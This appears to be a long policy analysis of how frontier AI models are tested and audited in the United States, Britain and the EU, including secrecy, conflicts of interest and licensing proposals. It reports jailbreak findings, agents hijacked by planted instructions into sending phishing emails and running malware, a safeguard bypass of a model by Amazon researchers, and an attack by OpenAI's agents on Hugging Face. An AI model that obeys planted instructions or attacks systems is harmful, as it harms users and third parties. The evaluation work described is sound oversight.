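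On August 3 a White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not describe its contents, name anyone who had seen it or give a start date. Staff discussed it with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

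### What a bad result can trigger

A bad result under the order has no automatic legal consequence. If a model crosses the threshold, the government can ask for early access. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, so a developer may refuse the request or release a model that did badly.

But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export-control power that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days after the order. A voluntary test could therefore provide the evidence for a compulsory restriction. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how Anthropic's suspension affects companies' willingness to cooperate. A company that fears a suspension has a reason to avoid testing, although officials might treat a refusal as a warning sign.

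The government can also act on a bad result without restricting anyone. It can ask the developer to fix the model, or start fixing vulnerable systems before the model is released. This is probably the most valuable use of an early test, because other developers are likely to reach the same abilities within months.

In practice, companies seem to have less freedom than the order gives them. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web has argued that secret benchmarks, undisclosed thresholds and the 30-day preview together amount to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that reporting security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary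 step. UA.News, relaying the story from Anadolu Agency and Axios in *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, found no stated penalty for failing to report.

### Britain's voluntary access

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI and a longer record of published testing, but its access to models also depends on agreements with developers and is easily interrupted. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Politico. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior US official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models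 from UK agency*.

Anthropic had already kept Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on September 22. He says this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. "Declined" may be too strong if Anthropic was doing what its own government asked. OpenAI refused to comment, so it is unclear whether it withheld either of its models.

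Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. His account and the official's statement could both be true if US agencies had finished with Astra first. The British institute may therefore face a delay rather than a permanent loss of access. A delay still matters because a tester who gets a model after launch can't influence the launch. The institute could test the public version through an ordinary account, but only with the safeguards on.

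The White House's reason was that it wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners saw the models. This is a sensible reason to want to see them first, but it means treating an allied government's tester partly as a source of risk. It also weakens the claim that public institutes are independent of the countries where the developers are based. British officials can't order an American company to hand over a model, and neither the government nor UK AISI has special power to stop its release.

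### The European Union's legal powers

The EU has given its testers legal powers. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

An investigation might begin with the scientific panel, a group of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts, but it cannot restrict the model.

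The AI Office can ask the developer for documents. If those don't settle whether the developer is complying, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The office can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the demand, along with the fine for refusing.

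If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer take measures to reduce the risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These requests are binding in effect because a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026, so they have little track record.

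| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| How testers get access | Voluntary agreements with CAISI, and the voluntary framework under the order | Voluntary agreements | The AI Office can demand it, with fines for refusal |
| When they test | Before and after release | Usually before release, if the developer agrees | When the AI Office has grounds to investigate |
| After a bad result | A request for repairs, or powers under other laws such as export controls | Advice to the developer and to ministers | A request to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, with fines for ignoring it |

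The EU procedure would have addressed several complaints about the Fable 5 suspension, because a developer would receive written reasons and could go to court. But the procedure would be much slower than Lutnick's letter, and the Act does not require the AI Office to test a model before it goes on sale, which leaves most early testing to developers.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models with systemic risk. They can skip the outside test if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and publicly for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. They also promise some outside researchers free access to released models and protection from legal retaliation, much like the safe harbour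 that Longpre and colleagues proposed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary and Meta refused, but it must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The code's outside evaluators can be private firms that the developer selects and pays. The EU has therefore combined a public investigator with private testing, and the AI Office learns of bad results from private tests mainly through reports the developer has to file.

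### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The claim that government institutes are neutral usually means that they do not favour one company over another. CAISI's tests of Chinese models raise the question of whether they are also neutral between countries. On September 30, 2025, it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models' weights. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, while CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. Its main findings favoured the American models in every area:

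- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- AI agents running on that model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.
- The best US model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.
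- One of the US models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many narratives that CAISI classed as inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims.

The first two findings are about security, and the first is a direct measure of misuse safeguards. The last is about political bias, and the price comparison is better suited to promoting American products. Lutnick used the report in much that way, saying it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

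Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, attacked the evaluation in his essay *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft in the models, yet had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national security threat. He was right that nothing in the results suggested sabotage. But a model can be dangerous without a backdoor, and a company choosing a model for an AI agent would want to know that the model is easy to hijack.

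The jailbreak comparison has a different weakness. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, but closed American models such as GPT-5 are available only through their developers' services, which can add further protection. The closed models may therefore have had safeguards that DeepSeek's lacked. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, an open-weight American model, but the single figure of 8% for the US models does not show its individual result.

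Earlier tests suggest that this could matter a lot. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. Their attack succeeded every time on DeepSeek's R1 and 96% of the time on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. It succeeded 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview. These models are old now, but the results support CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's safeguards were very weak. They give less support to the idea that the safeguards were weak because DeepSeek is Chinese.

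A jailbreak test is also less informative for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights and some skill can retrain it to stop refusing. What the model can do without safeguards matters more for misuse. CAISI found DeepSeek behind the American models in this respect, which makes its poor safeguards somewhat less alarming.

CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from Moonshot AI, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Officials who only wanted to belittle Chinese models would be unlikely to have published that. The numbers may well be accurate, and researchers can repeat much of the work because the weights are public. The stronger evidence of bias is that CAISI released critical reports about foreign rivals while keeping most of its tests of American models confidential. Before it became CAISI in 2025, it published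 joint reports with UK AISI on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, so it could do the same for current American models if the developers and the administration agreed.

### Secrecy

The administration's secrecy about the August framework has drawn the most criticism. Semafor's columnist noted that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars. He also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top American models and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, a downloadable Chinese model would not be tested, even if its safeguards were far weaker.

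Testers have good reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, and publishing a detailed test of cyber abilities might give attackers ideas. CAISI's work with Scale AI, a private company that supplies data to AI developers, shows how a tester can publish a summary without giving away the test. Their chemistry benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on topics useful for both legitimate chemistry and weapons. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models. Even when a model recognised that a question could be dangerous, it still answered in most cases, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. However, Meta owns a large stake in Scale, which makes the claim of neutrality harder to defend.

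The reasons for hiding test questions don't apply to the procedure. The White House could publish who decides, how long a developer has to respond and what kinds of restriction may follow, and doing so wouldn't help any attacker. Reuters' *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* reported that a White House official didn't even give details of how the government would report results.

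### Staff and political pressure

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about one eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also running the centre.

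Money affects the quality of the tests. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI had fewer people than the big companies and less access to the computing power needed for rigorous testing. She thought the May agreements might help by bringing it more resources. But if those resources come from the developers, CAISI will depend more on the companies it tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Government funding would be better because Congress would control it.

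Two anonymous former officials also told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The centre had already stopped publishing its safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right about the influence, but findings are hard to check if nobody outside the White House sees them.

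In the longer version of the story that HeadTopics carried, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected more broadly that the administration was overlooking consumer protection, privacy and civil rights by treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Treating misuse testing as a national security matter is often appropriate, but it becomes a problem when the same officials also promote the industry, buy its products or, as with Anthropic and the Pentagon, are in a dispute with one of the companies.

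Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, proposes two changes to the order. Liu objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE's security engineering centre, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and they don't take money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

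She also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital network or a utility currently can't find out how to qualify for early access, and outsiders can't tell whether the government chose its partners for their security needs or for their political connections.

Liu slightly overstates the NSA's power, because the order makes the Treasury and CISA jointly responsible for developing the benchmark. But one official still has the final say on a classified standard, so a second technical opinion would be valuable. The research centres would be less help against political pressure. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, so those centres would be checking their own sponsor's work. They could resist pressure more easily if they also had to send their findings to Congress, classified where necessary.

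## The case for licensed independent auditors

Governments could leave misuse testing to private firms and nonprofits, and decide only which of them are fit to do it. Financial audit works this way in the United States. A publicly traded company hires an accounting firm to check its books, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit created by Congress, registers and inspects the accounting firms. Supporters want a similar system for AI companies, and usually call the auditor an independent verification organisation (IVO). *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed, independent body of experts that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness.

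Such a body might have helped settle how serious Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was. An auditor trusted by both sides could have repeated the test on several models, using harder targets than Amazon did.

### The lessons of Enron

Licensing alone does not make auditors independent. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved years of misleading accounts.

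In 2002 Congress created the oversight board and barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also introduced a cooling-off period, under which an accounting firm cannot audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. US rules already stopped auditors from owning shares in their clients. Anyone designing audits for AI companies faces the same questions, and the proposals so far are mostly less strict.

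### What an AI audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most detailed proposal. Its 48 authors include Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all test AI models. These organisations would be obvious candidates to carry out audits if they became compulsory, so some of the authors could benefit from the proposal.

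In *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit is a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to non-public information. It covers four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system
- theft of a model or of users' data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

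For each of these, the auditor checks whether the company's claims are true and compares the company's practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice.

An independent audit is much broader than a safeguard test. An auditor of Fable 5 would try to jailbreak it, but might also examine how Anthropic decided where the safety margin should end, how it vets the organisations that get Mythos 5, and how its staff respond to jailbreak reports.

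The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
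| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines a wider range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include the model's internals, interviews with staff, and records of how the company trained the model, allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. A company could protect its secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The paper also suggests having an AI system summarise documents that are too sensitive to share.

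A low level of access is enough for some disputes. To check Amazon's bypass, an auditor would need little more than the prompts and ordinary accounts for Fable 5 and its competitors. Checking Anthropic's figures for its new classifier would take more access, including to the company's own test records.

To address conflicts of interest, the paper calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, presumably including shareholdings and other paid work. It also calls for cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and for standard contract terms so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Finally, it calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

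Disclosure is weaker than the prohibitions that apply to accountants. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has since proposed firmer limits for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

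*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the accounting board. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full audit report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

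### AEF-1, requirement by requirement

The AI Evaluator Forum already has a standard for evaluations, AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 4, 2025, and says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR's staff helped write the standard. Unlike a licence, AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, and the evaluator fills in a checklist to show whether the evaluation met the standard's conditions.

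Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise most of the requirements, and a critic of the standard, Joe Bak-Coleman, quotes the clauses on control and conflicts of interest:

- Technical access: evaluators can at least send the model open-ended queries. Ideally they can also examine its internals.
- Computing power: they have enough for repeated and exploratory tests.
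- Time: they have long enough for a thorough assessment.
- Analytic autonomy: they decide on the scope and methods and how to present the results.
- Freedom from control: the developer does not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Conflicts of interest: the evaluator clearly discloses any that are relevant. The standard asks specifically about shareholdings and about staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.
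- Transparency: the evaluator explains its methods.

Two of the tests of Fable 5 show how these conditions might apply. UK AISI had about two days with the launch version, which would probably not count as enough time for a thorough assessment. Amazon's test might do surprisingly well on independence, because Anthropic did not control Amazon and a competitor can apparently meet the standard by disclosing that it competes with the developer. Transparency would be the larger problem, since few outsiders have seen Amazon's paper.

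### Bak-Coleman's objections

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026), Bak-Coleman compared AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest policies of scientific and medical journals. He complained that the standard has obvious loopholes and that its roughly 19 pages and 39 references don't draw on the large literature about conflicts of interest.

The clearest loophole concerns employment. The checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation team "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully be left out. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

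- METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment in an assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was discussing a job with the company.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his recent employment.
- A former OpenAI consultant, listed as a contributor to the company's own report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

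Bak-Coleman is right about the question. But AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and job talks are plainly a potential conflict. METR seems to have treated them as one, since Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosure section of METR's own assessment. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any that remain. This is a reasonable defence of METR, but the checklist still needs fixing. A less scrupulous evaluator could answer the question truthfully and disclose nothing more. Asking about the past few years and pending job offers would fix this with little extra effort. The cooling-off period in *Frontier AI Auditing* would go further by keeping people with such ties off the audit.

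Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but doesn't forbid its competitors from doing so. OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaking that clause, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it. He contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for writing medical guidelines, which treat a link to a competing manufacturer as a conflict of interest. A panel member with such a link can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

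Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, an AI research company that OpenAI named as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

This objection also holds up against the clause he quotes, and it matters a great deal for misuse testing, where a harsh finding can take a competitor's product off the market. Amazon's interest in Anthropic's success or failure was well known, but an auditor that a rival quietly controlled would look neutral. The Evaluator Forum's September letter partly fixes the problem because its rule against ownership covers all frontier AI companies, not just the one under test, but the letter applies to embedded evaluators and has no legal force.

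He also argues that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, one man invests in an AI company and funds the nonprofit that evaluates it. AEF-1's clause on control would not prevent this, because the donor is not the developer.

Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and the next wave of such funding depends on two AI companies going public. Donors who expect to profit from a listing may not welcome a finding that delays it, although Redwood's staff might not know or care what those donors want.

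METR's funding rules are stricter than anything Bak-Coleman finds in AEF-1. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does, however, use large amounts of free tokens (units of model use) from the companies. The stated rule covers employees, but a donor who only owns shares in an AI company could still have a conflict.

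The most difficult objection is that an evaluator who wants the developer to invite it back has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody threatens it. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure face this kind of pressure without any explicit censorship. A voluntary standard can require the evaluator to disclose its access arrangement, but it can't oblige the developer to renew it.

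Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic gave METR non-public material about one of its risk reports, and in May METR (2026) said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This did not end the relationship, as METR went on to carry out the assessment of Anthropic that Bak-Coleman criticises, but a less prominent evaluator might not feel as safe. A legal duty to be audited would help more, provided the developer could not replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one.

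In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the first part of his critique, Bak-Coleman (2026) complains more broadly that many members of the Evaluator Forum share personnel and grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the work on AI's existential risks. He adds that the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These connections are a good reason to want disclosure, and perhaps an auditor from outside this circle. They do not establish his stronger claim that the evaluations are "clearly captured". He gives examples of past employment and competitor investment, but he does not identify any finding that changed because of them.

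### Which laws require an audit

American legislators have started to write IVOs into law, but most of the new laws create or register auditors without requiring AI developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues describe the main measures on IVOs and audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are broader transparency laws.

| Law | Who must do what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have qualified, independent outsiders audit them for catastrophic risk every year | From 2028 |
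| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want to be IVOs must obtain a designation from the state | By 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state | By 2029 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | From January 2027 |
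| Connecticut HB 5222 | The state can choose up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its standards | Pilot passed in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed federal law) | Large frontier developers would have to undergo assessment by licensed IVOs | Every six months, if Congress passes it |

Only Illinois has clearly made regular audits compulsory. In California, an IVO must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. It can then use its designation to win customers, but no developer has to hire it. AB 1405 is even weaker as a safety measure because it identifies auditors to the state but does not ensure that anyone will audit the most dangerous models.

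A register would still give governments a list of auditors to call for a second opinion on a jailbreak, and the state could remove incompetent auditors from the list. But an AI company that expects a bad result can avoid the audit.

SB 53 takes a different approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes it as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. The public gets the safety framework and a report on each new model. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A large developer must also say in its report on a new model how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can comply by truthfully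 saying that none were.

New York's law is similar but gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. Neither law requires the developer to hire an auditor, so officials will mostly read the developer's own account.

Connecticut's pilot could provide early evidence on whether IVOs work, since the state sets the risk standards and chooses the auditors. Virginia has told a state commission to study whether IVOs are feasible and useful there, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

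The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would go furthest. Under it, IVOs would need a licence through the Commerce Department and would check that developers were reducing catastrophic risks. A separate federal proposal, the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make CAISI the main licensing body, so the government institute would judge other testers as well as doing some testing itself.

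Federal licensing would not keep politics out of audits. The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 in June, and under the FRONTIER AI Act it could affect the livelihood of any auditor who disagreed with such a decision. The nonprofit board that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes would be more independent of ministers and officials, but the government would still approve its standards.

Voluntary commitments are spreading faster than legal duties. Six technology companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator in an accord they signed at the White House in September, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts to recommend by November whether the state should require evaluators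 to be embedded in the leading AI companies, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

### Too few auditors

Compulsory audits would need many more auditors than exist now. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, that the AI companies suddenly wanted to work with after the summer's incidents. The field is so small that the same people appear repeatedly. Conrad Stosz, for example, heads governance at Transluce, chairs the Evaluator Forum, was lead author of AEF-1, and co-wrote both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the Carnegie report.

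Stricter independence rules would make the shortage worse at first. Many of the people who know how to attack a frontier model's safeguards learned to do it at an AI company, and a long cooling-off period would exclude them just as audits became compulsory. People also move into AI companies. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

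Money is another limit. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable business model. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund instead. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test. More commercial demand would bring in more auditors, but also more of these contracts.

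Supporters answer that the supply of auditors can grow before the main duties begin, and Illinois gives companies until 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several tiers of accreditation, so a small firm could qualify in one specialty, and would let auditors subcontract or form consortia when none has all the necessary skills. Ziosi and her co-authors agree that California needs a stronger system of evaluators, but see this as a reason to build one now. Large consulting firms are also entering the field. Anthropic has worked with Accenture to set up an evaluation business, according to Kalkar and colleagues, though an auditor that starts out as a developer's partner will have to work harder to prove its independence.

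A licence also does not provide computing power or access to models. Adan and colleagues studied twelve evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for infrastructure were never more than partly independent. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute designed tasks about fraud and phishing, while Singapore and Britain led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself.

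The study treats evaluators that rely on free credits from a provider as having only partial control, because the provider can withdraw the credits. By that measure, even METR, which has strict rules on donations, partly depends on the companies it assesses. Legislators could reduce this dependence by requiring developers to give any licensed auditor access and computing power on equal terms.

### Methods that are still immature

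AI auditors have nothing comparable to the rules that accountants have developed over decades for checking a company's books. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and called the evaluation of more complex systems "a mess". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings.

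This criticism comes from evaluators discussing their own field, so it deserves to be taken seriously. If it is right, a licence could give a weak test more authority than it deserves. A company could advertise that its model had passed a licensed audit when the auditor had only failed to find a jailbreak in the time available.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT concludes that whether outside assessment helps depends on the details, not that governments should give up on it.

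Kalkar and colleagues propose a useful safeguard against overclaiming. Each finding should state the exact version of the system, the uses and conditions it covers, and anything the auditor did not examine. If the developer changes the model, someone has to assess it again. An annual audit of Fable 5 completed at launch would have been out of date within a month, when Anthropic added its new classifier.

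*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends different schedules for different parts of an audit. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture periodically, review the company again after a new release or serious incident, and automatically monitor settings that can change overnight. A conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held. This approach suits jailbreaks better than an annual inspection would, but it requires permanent access that few developers have given anyone.

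The Carnegie report gives another reason not to wait for perfect methods. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may expose people to serious harm, and governments can learn which methods work only if developers produce evidence. This supports starting with disclosure and limited audits more strongly than it supports letting a licensed auditor decide whether a product may be sold, because a mistaken result would do much more damage in the second case.

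### Catastrophes and ordinary harm

Kalkar and colleagues object that the new laws and bills focus too much on the most advanced models and on catastrophes. They want IVOs to examine AI systems where people use them. The same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another, and only the second use may need an audit. Two of the four authors work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and could gain business from a broader mandate, but they do not want every system audited. They suggest that legislators choose by criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm would be, and whether existing regulators can check the system.

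To assess misuse, auditors still need to examine the model itself, because testing how a bank uses Fable 5 would not show what a criminal could do with it. CDT's concern that assessments may neglect the harms that affect people most still applies, because fraud and harassment can hurt many people without any single incident counting as a catastrophe.

The legal definitions can also exclude serious misuse. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. For cyberattacks, it also requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. Amazon's researchers guided Fable 5 through several manual steps, so a criminal attack carried out the same way might fall outside the definition, however large the damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a broader scope because its category of intentional misuse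 includes cyberattacks whether or not a person directs them.

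## Whether an evaluator with a stake in the result can be trusted

A licensed auditor can still have a stake in the result. Almost everyone who can test a frontier model gains or loses from the findings, and testers with different stakes have reasons to want different results.

| Tester | What it stands to gain or lose | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that the developer hires | Repeat business | Lenient |
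| Nonprofit that needs the developer's cooperation | The next invitation | Lenient |
| Nonprofit whose donors own shares in AI companies | Future grants | Lenient towards those companies |
| Vendor of AI security products | Sales of protection | Harsh |
| Rival developer | Customers who switch | Harsh |
| Cloud host that invests in the developer and also competes with it | All of its interests at once | Unclear |

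Amazon belongs in the last row, and the public record of its dealings with Anthropic shows why its motive is so hard to read.

### Amazon's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, through notes that can convert into non-voting shares. In November 2024 it announced another $4 billion, bringing the total to $8 billion. Much of this money comes back to Amazon. According to press reports cited in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, Anthropic agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. The aicentral newsletter mentions a $100 billion commitment made in April 2026 but gives no source.

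Amazon also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, and has a licence to use Claude in its own products. It sells access to its Titan and Nova models there too.

If a report leads to Claude being taken off the market, Amazon's shares in Anthropic may lose value, Anthropic will buy less computing power from Amazon while Claude is offline, and Bedrock's customers will lose a model they were paying for. But some of those customers will switch to another model on Bedrock, perhaps one of Amazon's. Amazon may also gain goodwill from officials whose agencies buy its cloud services, and it will avoid blame for hosting a model that criminals have learned to misuse.

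Nobody outside the two companies can add these up, because the size of Amazon's shareholding and its share of the revenue are not public. Even if the total were known, it would show only what Amazon stood to gain, and Jassy could have acted for other reasons.

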